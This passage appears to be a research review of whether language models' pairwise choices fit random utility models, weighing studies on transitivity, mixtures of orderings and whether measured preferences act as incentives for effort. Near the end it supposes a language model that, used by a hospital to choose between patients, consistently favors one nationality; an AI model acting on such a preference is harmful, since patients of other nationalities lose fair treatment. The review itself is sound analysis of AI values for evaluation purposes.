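| 78% | Strong | Equal-variance Thurstone, among others |
| 65% | Moderate | Gaussian with unequal variances or correlations |
| 55% | Weak | Mixture of orderings, but no Gaussian model |
| 40% | None | Mixture of orderings, but no Gaussian model |
| 20% | None | No random utility model |

People often violate strong transitivity. He and Natenzon describe an experiment in which prison inmates judged which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates were right 85% of the time when the rectangles had similar shapes, but only 67% of the time when the smaller one had a different shape, although the difference in area was the same. When they compared the two smaller rectangles with each other, they chose each half the time, so strong transitivity would have required them to be right at least 85% of the time in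 both cases. This violation doesn't suggest that the inmates had several conflicting ideas of area.

### Strong-transitivity failures in seven models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the strong form on seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The last task uses characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

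The test sorts the items by average win rate and calculates how far each triple falls short of strong transitivity. It then compares the average shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated datasets, where the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two items' average win rates. The observed shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. The typical excess ranged from almost zero to 9 percentage points when the prompt and the order of options were fixed.

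The analysis with a fixed order always puts the lower-numbered item first, or always second, so a preference for the first option can create intransitivity. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1.1, and the model adds 1 to the utility of whichever option comes first. With the lower number first, item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3 and item 3 beats item 1. The main analysis avoids this by pooling both orders, but it also pools four versions of the prompt, which might elicit different preferences. Fixing the prompt while averaging the two orders would address both problems.

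The labels may add another bias. The published algorithm assigns each pair of items two random letters and keeps them for all of that pair's comparisons. If a model tends to choose some letters over others, each pair has its own bias, which the simulated datasets do not include. The paper does not report a test with fixed labels.

Even if the failures are real, they do not count against the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues in *Utility Engineering*. That model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues nevertheless include it in their target, which they describe as any random utility model with independent noise from one distribution.

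### One ordering or several

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several internally consistent orderings. Their mixture model draws one of up to five components for each comparison. The outcome is then either a coin flip or a Bradley-Terry choice with that component's own utilities. The next table gives the effective number of components, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. An asterisk marks fits that converged poorly.

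| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

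These counts do not closely track the transitivity failures. OLMo 3 had the largest excess shortfall reported for half-lives, 7.7 percentage points, but the mixture used only one component for it. Several orderings therefore can't explain its failures.

The highest component counts are also unreliable. On simulated data, the method recovered the components less well when there were five, when their utilities were highly correlated, or when coin flips dominated. The paper describes recovery as faithful for up to four components, but the simulations it lists used one, two, three and five. All the simulated data came from the mixture model, so these tests don't show what the method would find in data from a single Gaussian model with unequal variances.

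A mixture model fitted to a language model's choices might well have several components. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two components, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the largest component. An unequal-variance Gaussian model would account for the same inconsistency by giving Denver a large variance. If Denver jumps between two positions, it should beat every mid-sized city about equally often, whereas under the Gaussian model its win rate should rise steadily as its opponents get smaller.

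The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as Bradley-Terry in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. This is evidence against equal variances. But the researchers did not fit an unequal-variance Gaussian model, which would have 98 free parameters for 50 items, compared with 254 for a five-component mixture. They acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish several orderings from correlated noise.

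As with correlated utilities, revealing the orderings may require three-way rankings, even when the mixture is correct. A model that uses the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half splits 50-50 on every pair, as an indifferent model does.

The mixture fitted to the Moral Machine data from people has three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women, and its ranking resembles that of Gemma 4 (a rank correlation of 0.68). The second, with 26%, favors people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Because the data combine answers from many respondents, these components could represent different groups of people. For a single language model, components would have to represent variation from one answer to the next.

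GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. This majority cycle breaks weak transitivity, so it counts against every Gaussian model. However, it is one example from 19,600 possible triples, and with so many triples some cycles will appear by chance. The paper's main table reports failures of strong transitivity and of a product rule that holds only for Bradley-Terry. Even the equal-variance Thurstone model breaks the product rule, so those failures are not evidence against Gaussian noise. A count of majority cycles beyond what sampling error predicts would be more informative.

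### Tests that could refute any Gaussian model

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested weak transitivity directly. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, with the violations covering seven principles such as fairness and loyalty. The choice probabilities came from the models' output probabilities, so they had no sampling error. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 satisfied weak transitivity. The other 24 contained majority cycles, which no Gaussian model can produce.

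Only 13 of the 60 sets were consistent with any mixture of orderings, but the test makes no allowance for small deviations. If a model chooses A over B 99.9% of the time and B over C 99.9% of the time, it fails unless it also chooses A over C at least 99.8% of the time. Each set also presented the options in only one order, so a preference for the first or second option could have caused some of the cycles. Reversing the order changed the ranking of principles, or the violations found, in 26 of 30 cases.

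When the team averaged each model's choices over both orders and six sets of scenarios, four of the five models satisfied both conditions. The averaged choices of the fifth, Llama 4, formed cycles in 11 of 35 triples, compared with about 9 expected from coin flips. Averaging may remove a bias, but it can also hide inconsistency. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged choices were consistent with a mixture of orderings, although none of the 12 sets of choices that went into the average was.

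In an earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) asked ten Llama models to choose between gambles and combined their choices from both presentation orders. They found fewer problems, with substantial evidence of intransitivity in only 11 of 600 tests, all in models trained for chat or to follow instructions.

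Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, retested outcomes from *Utility Engineering* by making them better or worse in steps, which gave 100 ladders of seven versions each. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven versions in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not rise steadily with size.

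This design can refute all Gaussian models. Suppose a language model chooses an improved version over the original 95% of the time, and the original over some other statement 70% of the time. Gaussian models satisfy moderate transitivity, which requires the language model to choose the improved version over the other statement at least 70% of the time, and a real fall to 60% would violate this. However, the measure counts a fall of even one answer in 20 as a failure, so some failures may be due to chance.

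### Preferred outcomes as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a language model works harder for an outcome it chooses consistently. Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

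Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the work won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the pieces written under the two versions without seeing the promised outcomes.

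| Comparison | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was small. The other comparisons show that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the change. Larger utility gaps did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

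In three of the four areas, both the high-utility and the low-utility outcome would save lives, so the test often compared two good causes. Even so, high-utility outcomes produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. The writing was worse when the outcome was harmful, which shows that consequences can affect it, but training to avoid harm may explain this without the fitted utilities.

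Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the measured preferences do not act as incentives and that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". The first conclusion is well supported for these models and tasks, but the second goes further than the experiment, because a preference can influence decisions without influencing effort. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

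### What a good fit shows

The tests in *Utility Engineering* could have counted against its hypothesis by showing that large models' choices formed cycles in a quarter of triples, changed with the language of the question, or failed to predict open-ended answers. Cycles were rare across 500 varied outcomes, which is good evidence that the largest models' averaged choices mostly follow one order. Weak transitivity is therefore a reasonable approximation for those data, though other studies found many failures with different questions.

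However, choices can fit a single set of utilities without expressing values. Gemma 4's choices about city populations fit one, but the utilities reflect what the model has learned about cities, not a preference for large ones. Similarly, a model asked which outcome it prefers might answer with its estimate of what people approve of, and the fit would be just as good. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict choices from the models' internal activations, but this shows only that the activations contain the relevant information.

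The fitted utilities also depend on the role the prompt gives the model. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. Utilities fitted to a model's default answers therefore describe only one way of using it.

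For some uses, it doesn't matter whether the fitted utilities are values the model holds. If a hospital used a language model to choose between patients, a consistent preference for one nationality would harm patients of other nationalities even if the model had no goals. The hospital could use the fitted utilities to detect this preference beforehand, provided the test questions resembled the decisions the model would make.
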